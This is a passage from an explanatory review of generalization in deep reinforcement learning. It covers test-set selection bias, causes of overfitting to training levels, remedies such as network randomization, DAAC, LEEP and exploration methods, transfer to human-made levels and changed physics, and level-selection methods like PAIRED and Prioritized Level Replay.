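Even if an agent never trains on the held-out levels, researchers can use its scores on them to choose the learning rate, network size and other settings. Suppose they try 20 settings, and each produces an agent that completes 80% of new levels. If each test has an independent error of about 4 points, the best of the 20 results will be about 87.5% on average, but the agent that achieved it would still complete only 80% of fresh levels.

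Researchers sometimes choose settings by their test scores, which biases the reported results. *Prioritized Level Replay* describes a search that compared settings by mean test return, using four trials of each setting on all sixteen games. The returns were raw, so games with large score ranges probably influenced the choice more. Choosing a training checkpoint by its test score causes the same bias. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the maximum score instead of the final one could change results by more than the difference between algorithms.

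With unlimited seeds, researchers can generate new test levels for every comparison, but this solves only part of the problem. It prevents them from repeatedly benefiting from luck with one set of levels, but they still learn what works on levels from this generator. If they choose a regularization strength by testing agents on a million levels, those levels have influenced the result, even though each agent trained on only 200. This is close to the environment overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues described, with a level generator in place of a single environment.

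Even on new levels, an agent's results depend partly on luck in the training run. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) used several programs to search for good settings, then retrained agents with those settings on new training seeds. In the pendulum task Acrobot, scored so that lower is better, the program DEHB found settings that averaged 71 on a single tuning seed but 341 on new seeds. Random search with three tuning seeds did much better, with the score rising only from 88 to 99. In Procgen's BigFish, settings from another program performed about five times worse on new seeds than on the tuning seeds.

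Unequal tuning effort can also make one method look better than another. Eimer and colleagues report that the Procgen method IDAAC had a tuning budget of 810 training runs, while their own search programs had 16 or 64. They recommend giving new methods and their competitors the same tuning budget. Conclusions can also depend on which games are used for tuning. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that conclusions varied widely when tuning used two of six environments, and noticeably less when it used three.

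The standard way to keep selection from inflating the test score is to choose settings and agents on a third set of levels, called a validation set. Mediratta and colleagues used 200 Procgen levels for training, 50 for validation, and 100 for the final test. This works if researchers look at the test levels only once, after making all their choices.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of levels, its success rate measured on 50 validation levels has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so researchers may well pick the wrong setting. Generating more validation levels is easy, but the final agent then depends on information from many more than 200 levels. The extra levels matter little when all the methods in a comparison use the same validation set, but they matter more when a paper claims that 200 levels are enough to learn a game.

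Researchers who revise their method after a disappointing test result have used their test levels as validation levels, so they need new test levels, which they can easily generate from unused seeds. But validating on levels from the same generator doesn't reveal whether the chosen settings work well only on that generator's levels.

### A reporting checklist

Most of these items follow recommendations by Keshari, Agarwal and colleagues, and Eimer and colleagues:

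- Report training return, held-out return and the random floor on both sets of levels, along with the gap.
- List the seeds of the training, validation and test levels, and give the number of episodes per level.
- Test a fixed version of each agent, with the same stated action rule on both sets, and fix the seed that determines the draw of levels.
- Give the number of training runs, the result of each run and an interval, and say whether the training levels varied between runs.
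- Describe how many settings each method tried, including the baselines, and which levels and training-run seeds guided the choice.
- Choose the statistical tests before looking at the results.

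## Why policies fail on new levels, and methods that help

Training reinforces whatever works on the training levels, including responses to a particular background or to the clock. After enough attempts, the agent has learned each level so well that it gets little practice at acting under uncertainty. Researchers have tied parts of the generalization gap to several such causes and tested a remedy for each. Most of the scores below date from 2018 to 2023, so they show which ideas helped rather than how well today's best agents play.

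### Backgrounds and scoreboards

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used saliency maps to study what agents respond to in the Sonic benchmark. These maps show which parts of an image most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and other background objects. Because the game is deterministic, an agent can use the timer as a guide to its position on a familiar level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 in training.

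They then trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Mean reward on the 11 test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN, where the standard deviation between runs was about 40. The improvement is probably real, but test scores stayed far below 5,000, so the scoreboard was only a small part of the problem.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent relies on features of the picture that have nothing to do with how the game works. To study it alone, they kept the rules of a task fixed and changed only what the agent sees. In their model,

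observation = (f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the game, f is the same on every level, and g_θ depends on the level number θ.

A toy example shows how a policy can do perfectly in training and still fail on a new level. Suppose the right action is a number x, and the observation contains x twice, once in a fixed place and once scrambled in a way specific to the level. A policy can take a share α of its answer from the fixed copy and the rest from the scrambled one. Once it has learned to unscramble a single training level, its output there is αx + (1 − α)x = x, so it gets perfect reward for every α. A new level scrambles x differently, so only α = 1 still works. For a simple linear control task, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent from random initial weights leaves some dependence on the level-specific part of the observation. In their experiments with a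 related task, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

One family of remedies makes memorization harder in general. Cobbe and colleagues tested several with IMPALA-CNN on their fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels:

- L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, so the network can't depend on any single one.
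- Batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch of pictures, which adds some noise because the batches differ.
- Cutout, a form of image augmentation, covers parts of each picture with rectangles of random size and colour.

L2 regularization, dropout, batch normalization and cutout each narrowed the gap between training and test scores or raised the test score, though dropout helped less than L2. The best settings were an L2 weight of 10⁻⁴ and a dropout rate of 10%. Combining L2, batch normalization and cutout was only slightly better than using one of them, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the methods address much the same causes.

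These remedies appear less effective when the test changes the artwork. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on one CoinRun level and tested them with different backgrounds. Agents trained with each method in the table completed the original version of the level at least 93% of the time.

| Method | Success with new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 34.6 |
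| PPO with dropout | 25.3 |
| PPO with batch normalization | 31.5 |
| PPO with L2 regularization | 34.1 |
| PPO with cutout | 41.9 |
| PPO with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation | 43.1 |
| PPO with network randomization | 78.1 |

The toy example suggests why L2 didn't help here. The penalty α² + (1 − α)² is smallest at α = ½, so on a single level it favours a policy that uses both copies equally. The background never changes in the training data, so the data gives no evidence that it is irrelevant.

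Network randomization supplies the missing variation. Lee and colleagues put an extra convolutional layer between the picture and the policy, and gave it new random weights at every training iteration. The layer changes colours and textures but leaves the objects where they are. One picture in ten, on average, passes through unaltered, since training only on distorted pictures is difficult. A second term in the training objective pulls together the network's internal features for the two versions of a picture:

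total loss = policy loss + β ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖².

Here f is the random layer, h gives the features just before the policy's output, and β is a small constant. At test time, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random layers.

In a larger experiment, Lee and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels that used half of the available artwork and tested them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Agents with the random layer succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with cutout. They also tested agents in a small 3D maze from DeepMind Lab, where they changed the style of the walls and floors. Agents with the random layer scored 358 in new styles after training on one style, while ordinary PPO agents scored 218 after training on 16. For changes in style, varied distortions of one environment therefore helped more than 15 additional versions of it.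 These results don't show that the method helps with new layouts.

### Value estimates that depend on the level

PPO needs a value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. This estimate predicts the reward still to come, with later rewards counting slightly less. Usually one network produces both the policy and the value estimate, and only its last layers are separate.

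Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a cost of this sharing. Their example is a pair of levels from Ninja, a Procgen game where the goal is always to the right. The two levels open with the same situation in different colours, so the best action is the same. But a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal pays 10, and Procgen agents commonly discount rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, which makes the values of the two openings

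10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51.

Neither picture shows how far away the goal is. To predict both values correctly, the network has to recognize the level, for example by associating a black background with the higher value and a blue one with the lower. Since the policy uses the same internal features, its actions may come to depend on the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus found some direct evidence of this. In a Ninja episode, the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line, as they would if the agent could predict how many steps remained, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't. Hilton and colleagues saw a similar smooth rise in their CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels. Raileanu and Fergus also compared agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that those with less accurate value estimates did better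 on new levels. That correlation is weaker evidence, because adding levels makes values harder to predict and also improves generalization for other reasons.

Simply giving the policy and the value estimate separate networks doesn't work. In earlier experiments, agents trained this way learned much more slowly, and in many Procgen games they hardly learned at all. The policy's own learning signal is noisy, and much of what a shared network learns about the game comes from predicting values.

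Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore trains the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior, and it depends much less on the length of the level. In the Ninja example, wasting one step lowers the return by about 0.0098 in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one, a negligible gap compared with the 0.25 difference between the two levels' values. A separate network still estimates values, but its errors no longer change the policy network's features.

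An extended version, IDAAC, also aims to remove information about time from the policy network's features. A second small network receives those features for two moments of an episode and predicts which came first. Training pushes the policy network towards features that keep this prediction at 50-50.

Raileanu and Fergus compared the methods on all sixteen Procgen games under the standard easy protocol, with ten runs each. Both columns of the table use a scale on which plain PPO scores 100.

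| Method | Main change | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network randomization | Random layer distorts the picture | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | Chooses which levels to practise | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | Altered images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient | Partly separates policy and value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Separates them and predicts advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
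| IDAAC | Also hides the order of events | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Phasic Policy Gradient scored best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC scored better on new ones, as expected if predicting values makes a policy depend on the level. IDAAC scored only 1.4 points higher than DAAC, with a standard deviation of about 6 for each method, so nearly all of the benefit came from DAAC's design. Tests on four games support both parts of that design. Scores fell when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, and when a single network predicted both.

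The size of the improvement is less certain because the scores are normalized by PPO's and IDAAC had a large tuning budget. Raileanu and Fergus also say they lack a firm theoretical reason why predicting advantages should help. Hiding the order of events is expected to help in particular kinds of games, such as those where the agent sees only part of a level and has to reach a goal.

Network randomization worked very well with new backgrounds but did worse than plain PPO on both sets of Procgen levels. Procgen's new levels use the same artwork as its training levels, so the method protects against a change that doesn't occur in the test. It may also discard colours that an agent can use, for instance to tell fruit from other objects in FruitBot.

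### Acting without knowing the level

Even a policy with sensible features will sometimes be wrong about a new level, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to recover. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would be better there, even though it was the worse choice in every training zoo.

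Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives −1, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended.

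Suppose the training data supports four possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%. Several strategies would then have the following expected returns.

| Strategy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | −7.2 |
| Guess one of the four at random each time | −3.0 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | −2.2 |
| Guess the likeliest label, then at random | −1.4 |
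| Work through the labels from likeliest to least likely | −0.6 |

The first strategy is right 64% of the time and loses all 20 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.36 × 20 = 7.2. Working through the labels loses 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, for an average of 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.6. The middle row is for an agent that can't remember its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without a limit on guesses, such an agent should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here that means about 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%.

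The first and last strategies work equally well on training pictures because the first guess is always correct, so training doesn't favor the one that works better on new pictures. Ordinary classification doesn't have this problem because it allows only one guess, and choosing the most likely label is then best on new pictures too.

The general version uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see everything that determines what will happen. Start with a probability distribution over possible environments M, and update it with the evidence D from the training levels. This gives P(M | D), which says how plausible each environment still is. In the epistemic POMDP, every episode begins by drawing an M from this distribution, and the agent plays in it without being told which one it is. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from limited knowledge.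 A new maze may be visible in full, and yet the agent can't tell which of the rules consistent with its training applies there. If the initial distribution was right, a policy's expected return on new levels is exactly its return in this POMDP:

J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D).

When an agent is unsure which environment it is in, the best policy generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about the environment. Without memory, the best policy may have to be random. A policy that is probably optimal can still be a bad choice. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the agent is in an environment where pressing a switch gives +1, and a 5% chance that it is in one where pressing gives −30. Doing nothing always gives 0. Always pressing is optimal with 95% probability, but it returns 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 per step on average. Pressing at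 random half the time loses half as much.

An agent should act randomly only where it is unsure, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a general solution. For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right ten times in a row, with an exit at either the far left or the far right, and starts again after a wrong ending. Without memory, its best policy is to make the first choice at random and then keep going in that direction, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also errs on 10% of the later choices, it succeeds on 19% of attempts, and if it chooses at random throughout, on about one in 1,000.

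Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, approximates this with four PPO policies. Each trains on a random resample of the 200 training levels, drawn with replacement, so each misses some levels. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. With two policies, if one gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%, and the other gives the reverse, the combined policy chooses each half the time. If both give "left" 90%, it stays at 90%. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one.

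Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games known for large gaps between training and held-out performance. LEEP had higher held-out returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy, and LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so some of LEEP's benefit comes from combining several policies.

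Keshari reports that Zisselman and colleagues (2023) improved generalization in Procgen by having agents take exploratory actions on the test levels. Keshari's greedy agents scored poorly in Miner and Heist, which fits this result.

### Exploring more during training

Exploration during training can prepare an agent for situations that its best route never passes through. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a 5-by-5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach a neighbouring corner four steps away. In the test, it starts from a different corner. The agent uses a table with a separate entry for each square and action instead of a neural network, so it cannot apply anything it learns about one square's appearance to another.

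They compared two ways of exploring. One, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one that looks best. The other favours actions it has rarely tried, by choosing the action a with the largest

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q is the estimated return, N counts how often the agent has taken that action on that square, t is the number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Over 100 runs, both soon played perfectly from the training corner. From the new corner, the second reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did worse and varied widely. Jiang and colleagues had even chosen each method's settings by its test returns, which should have favoured the ε-greedy agents as much as possible.

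This tests new starting positions in a known layout, so it is easier than a new CoinRun level. Jiang and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in Procgen, because an agent on a new level makes mistakes and ends up in positions that a skilled player rarely visits. An agent that explored such positions in training may be able to recover.

EDE, a method for larger games, has to separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. Suppose several estimators all predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The outcome is uncertain, but the estimators agree, so visiting the state again will improve their predictions little. If one predicts 2 and another 8, more data would help. EDE trains several estimators on top of one shared network and directs exploration to places where they disagree. The distinction matters because levels that look alike can have different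 values, as in Ninja. Two methods that explored according to both kinds of uncertainty combined did worse on Procgen than plain DQN, although they do well on Atari.

Trained on the standard 200 easy levels, EDE had a median score on the full distribution of levels almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends. Its mean score was about the same as IDAAC's. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish, so tuning to all sixteen games can't explain the result. Some of the improvement may come from faster learning in general, since better exploration also helps an agent on its training levels.

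Researchers dispute how much of the benefit of exploration comes from having visited useful positions and how much comes from better internal features. In the grid with four rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents from 40 starting arrangements and varied how long the agents kept exploring. More exploration hardly changed the training return, but it raised returns from new starting squares and in layouts with moved doorways, whose states were unreachable in training. The team attributes the improvement in those layouts to better features. *Explore-Go* (2024) likewise argues that part of the effect Jiang and colleagues describe is an implicit form of learning better features. The experiment with the table shows that exploration can help without features, but it shows this only for positions the agent could have visited. In new layouts, a visited position can help only if it resembles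 the new one, so better features seem the more likely explanation there.

### Random actions in CoinRun and in the mazes

In the maze study, Zhang and colleagues found that sticky actions and random starts didn't stop agents from memorizing. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that randomness during training improved test scores more than L2, dropout, cutout or batch normalization. They added randomness either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by increasing PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The two methods helped about equally.

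The experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents could still memorize random rewards, while Cobbe and colleagues tested whether noise improves play on new levels of a game with consistent rules. In such a game, an agent can score well on the training levels by memorizing them or by learning the rules. Noise may favour learning the rules by making exact memories less reliable, even if the networks can still memorize. Even in the basic mazes with regular rewards, noise raised held-out scores a little.

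The games also differ in how many new situations a random action gives the agent to learn from. In a slow maze, a random step usually puts the agent on a square it has already visited, while in CoinRun a mistimed jump sends the character somewhere new, with enemies in different positions. This would fit the argument about exploration, although nobody seems to have tested the two games with the same kind of noise.

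The comparison within CoinRun is also not entirely even. Agents with added randomness or dropout trained for 512 million steps because they learned more slowly, while those with L2 trained for 256 million. Cobbe and colleagues also had little success combining the added randomness with the other methods, and couldn't identify why. They expected the randomness to help less in games that are already very random.

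### Network size and design

In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN generalized better than Nature-CNN, and a larger IMPALA-CNN generalized better still. The larger version had five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. (A residual block adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train, and channels are the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces.) Increasing the network's size further gave diminishing returns.

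Cobbe and colleagues then varied network width on Procgen. They multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN by 1, 2 and 4, which multiplies the number of weights by about 1, 4 and 16. The only other setting they changed was the learning rate, which they reduced for the wider networks. Wider networks did better on new levels after training on 500 levels, and they also learned faster with unlimited levels. Some games benefited much more than others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn. Because the wider networks were also better learners, we can't tell from the test scores alone how much of the improvement came from less overfitting.

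Networks with more room to memorize can still generalize better. Song and colleagues examined this with a purely linear policy. Adding linear layers doesn't let such a policy compute anything new, since the layers multiply out to a single matrix, yet the generalization gap shrank as they added more. The extra layers must therefore have changed which solution gradient descent finds among the many that are perfect in training.

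They also measured how much convolutional networks could memorize by showing them only the irrelevant part of the observation. In one such task, Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA-CNN could memorize 2 but not 5. The larger version of IMPALA-CNN couldn't memorize even 2, though it has the most weights of the three. In the maze study, by contrast, larger convolutional networks memorized random rewards better. So how readily a network memorizes depends on its structure and the kind of irrelevant information, as well as its number of weights.

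Network size alone is a poor predictor of test scores in CoinRun too. Song and colleagues trained well-known image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all of them reached the maximum score of 10 in training, but their rounded test scores ranged from 3.0 for AlexNet to 6.5 for Inception-ResNet. ResNet scored 5.5 in testing with either 50 or 152 layers.

Later studies don't always separate the effect of the network from that of the rest of the method. Keshari writes that Jesson and Jiang (2024) reported gains on Procgen from a larger architecture combined with a change to the learning algorithm, so the network may account for only part of the gains. Keshari also cites Beukman and colleagues (2026), who document that PPO often stops improving before it finds a policy that solves the task. An agent that stalls this way does badly on new levels without having overfitted, so a remedy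 for memorization won't help it much.

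## Testing on levels from a different source

Most of the improvements in the previous section were measured on new seeds of the training generator, so they don't show whether an agent can play the game or only the kind of levels that generator makes. To find out, researchers need test levels from another source, and the obvious first choice is a human designer.

### Human-made levels in four arcade games

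Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used four simplified arcade games. The player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed in Zelda, cross roads and rivers in Frogs, collect gems under fire in Solarfox, and collect at least ten gems among falling boulders and enemies in Boulderdash. Each game came with five human-made levels. The agents saw only the screen and learned with A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm from the 2018 maze study.

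In Zelda, agents trained on one of five human-made levels averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. They averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58 on the other four, and random play did better on three of these. Agents trained on four of the levels scored about 7 to 8 on each of them, but 1.91 on the fifth.

Justesen and colleagues studied the human-made levels and then wrote a level generator for each game. The Zelda generator builds a maze, removes some of its walls, and places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player. A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls how many dangerous or collectable objects a level has and how complicated its layout is. In Frogs and Boulderdash, it also controls the level's size.

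Every training episode used a newly generated level. Some agents always trained at difficulty 1. For others, the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, so it stopped rising when the agent won only about half of its episodes. The table gives the mean score on generated levels of difficulty 1, followed by the mean score on the five human-made levels.

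| Game | Fixed difficulty | Rising difficulty | Random play | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 4.4 / 1.4 | 4.5 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 8.4 |
| Solarfox | 32.4 / 28.4 | 21.4 / 17.3 | −4.6 / −2.5 | 51.8 / 46.0 |
| Frogs | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Boulderdash | 8.3 / 7.0 | 4.9 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 2.0 | 29.8 / 50.0 |

Rising difficulty was decisive in Frogs. Agents that trained only on the hardest levels never won one, while agents that began on small, easy levels eventually won 57% of them. In Boulderdash it backfired because the agents kept dying as soon as boulders and enemies appeared, so the difficulty never rose above 0.2 and they practised only on easy levels.

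Transfer to human-made levels varied just as much. The Solarfox agent trained at fixed difficulty got 63% of the best possible score on generated levels and 62% on human-made ones, though this was a single training run. The better Zelda agents dropped from 66% to 29%, and the Frogs agents dropped from a 57% win rate to zero.

Agents trained on four human-made Zelda levels did better on a fifth human-made level than agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels that rose in difficulty. After 60 million steps, the first group scored 1.91 on the fifth level and the second scored 0.96. But on hard generated levels, the first group scored 2.37 and the second scored 4.28.

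Justesen and colleagues compared generated levels with human-made ones by generating 1,000 hard levels per game, reducing every level to two coordinates and looking for clusters. The human-made Solarfox levels fell inside the clusters of generated levels. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels were far outside, probably because the human designers used a fixed amount of open space while the generator makes more varied caves. Both results are consistent with the agents' scores on the human-made levels. The Frogs results are less consistent. One human-made level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the other four lie near a cluster of generated levels and the agents failed on those too. Two coordinates leave out most of what a level contains, so levels that appear close together can still differ in ways that matter to a player. Transfer plausibly depends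 on how closely the generated levels resemble the test levels, but four games are too few to establish how strongly.

### Changing the physics

A human-made level can differ from a generated one in many ways at once, so when an agent fails on one, researchers can't tell which difference caused the failure. In simulated physics, they can test one difference at a time by changing a single number, such as the mass of a pendulum.

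In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made three versions of each of six control tasks. For the pendulum, the standard version fixes length and mass at 1. The random version draws each from between 0.75 and 1.25 at the start of every episode. Training on this version is a form of domain randomization, which means training on levels or settings drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The extreme version draws length and mass each from either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

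An agent trained and tested on the random version has to interpolate, since its test settings lie within its training range. It has to extrapolate when tested outside that range. Packer and colleagues measured how often agents reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres, because changing body weight can alter the reward without changing what counts as success. The table shows average success rates in percent.

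| Algorithm | Standard version only | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C with RL² | 46 | 46 | 34 |

EPOpt and RL² are methods for coping with varied environments. After a warm-up, EPOpt learns only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes with the same physics, so it can work out the current settings. Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms with varied training generalize better than these specialized methods. This conclusion is fair for RL², which was hard to train, but less so for EPOpt. EPOpt raised PPO's average in every column of the results table, although it made PPO worse in three of the six tasks, and A2C with EPOpt learned almost nothing.

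Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A2C balanced a pole on a cart in every interpolation test and scored 94% in extrapolation. On the task with a one-legged hopping robot, PPO's score dropped from 86% on the standard version to 40% in interpolation and 10% in extrapolation.

The extrapolation column combines three tests. In two of them the agent had trained only on the standard version, so the column partly reflects a lack of varied training. Extreme settings can also be harder in themselves, since a very long, light pole is difficult for any agent to balance. Packer and colleagues also trained and tested agents on extreme settings, which would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty, but their summary measures leave that test out.

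Varied training isn't always possible, for example when each setting would require building another robot. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in one setting and calculate what would have happened in nearby ones. To do this, they need to know how the next state and the reward change when a physical parameter changes slightly. Suppose a push raises an object's speed by 1/m, where m is its mass, and the agent trains with m = 1. A straight-line approximation predicts a gain of 0.9 for m = 1.1, close to the true 0.909, but for m = 1.5 it predicts 0.5, while the true gain is 0.667. Chapman and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error in the agent's estimated returns grows at most with the square of the distance from the training setting. The method therefore works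 best near that setting, and it doesn't apply to changes without a smooth formula, such as a new maze layout.

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO agents overfit when trained on a few versions of a simulated robot and tested on others with different physics. They used an evolutionary search to adjust the reward function until agents trained with it scored well on a separate validation set. This did about as well as domain randomization over the training and validation settings together, though the search needed only total scores from the validation settings and the agents never learned directly from those episodes.

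### Random seeds or chosen factors

Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks should allow more control of this kind. In a purely seed-driven benchmark like Procgen, researchers can choose how many levels to train on and little else. If an agent fails on a new level, researchers have to take the generator apart or label its levels to tell whether the layout, the artwork or the enemies caused the failure.

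Controllable factors also let researchers test new combinations. For example, an agent might train on levels where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then combines two familiar values that the agent has never met together. In Procgen, it is hard to verify that a combination is new. Kirk and colleagues would still keep seeds, since generators are often the only practical source of enough variety. They recommend benchmarks like MiniHack, a toolkit based on NetHack, in which researchers can specify parts of a level and let the generator fill in the rest.

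Researchers who design their own test variations have to choose which factors to vary, and that choice can bias the results. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a custom version of the Atari game Amidar with adjustable details, and showed that DQN agents can fail after small, plausible changes. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) also found that agents generalized poorly, but it proposes using the alternative modes and difficulty settings of Atari games. The original developers built these for human players, so the choice of variations is "free of experimenters' bias".

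Packer and colleagues' study shows that this concern is justified. They chose their ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the standard version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. The size of that policy's drop in performance therefore depends partly on the ranges they chose, though comparisons between algorithms on the same ranges are still informative.

But Atari modes lack some of the control that Kirk and colleagues want. Their survey lists the modes as varying starting states, appearance and dynamics, so a failure in a new mode may again have several causes. Seed-driven benchmarks also have some bias, because whoever wrote the generator decided what varies and how often. Explicit factors at least make such decisions easy to see and criticize, which seems a good reason to prefer them when the aim is to find out why an agent fails.

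### Unsupervised environment design

Choosing training levels by hand has similar problems. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers specify only what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and let an algorithm choose levels that suit the agent's current ability.

Domain randomization is the simplest way to choose training levels, because it picks them at random without considering the agent. But randomly placed walls rarely form long corridors, so the agent gets little practice at real mazes. Choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest doesn't work either, because those tend to be impossible to solve, with the goal walled in.

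Dennis and colleagues choose levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's return:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where θ is a level, U is the return, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that level. Suppose a solved maze is worth 10 points. If the agent always solves an easy maze, its regret there is 10 − 10 = 0. In an impossible maze its regret is 0 − 0 = 0. In a solvable maze where it averages 2, its regret is 8, so this is the one to practise on.

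The best policy is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret with the help of a second agent:

1. A level-building network, the adversary, places the start, the goal and then the walls one at a time.
2. The agent that the researchers want to train, the protagonist, plays the level several times. So does the second agent, the antagonist.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
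4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail. If quick solutions earn more reward than slow ones, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist learns, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

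Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the adversary and antagonist acting together can gain by changing their behaviour. They acknowledge that training with several learners may never reach an equilibrium.

*Prioritized Level Replay* needs no second agent and no control over the generator. It remembers the seeds of levels the agent has played and decides which to play again, based on how badly the agent predicted its rewards there. At each step, the prediction error is

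δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, V is the agent's estimate of the return still to come from a state, and γ is the discount factor. The level's score averages the size of the accumulated errors over an episode of T steps:

S = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |,

where λ controls how much later errors count. On a level the agent always solves, its predictions are accurate and the score is low. The score is also low on a level far beyond its ability, because the agent correctly expects to fail. High scores should come from levels it is just beginning to solve.

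The method then ranks the levels by score and gives each a weight of (1/rank)^{1/β}, where β determines how strongly the ranking matters. It also gives some weight to levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) P_score + ρ P_staleness.

Take three levels, ranked first, second and third, which the agent last played 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. With β = 1, the ranking alone would give them probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%, and staleness alone would give 10%, 30% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the final probabilities are about 50%, 28% and 22%.

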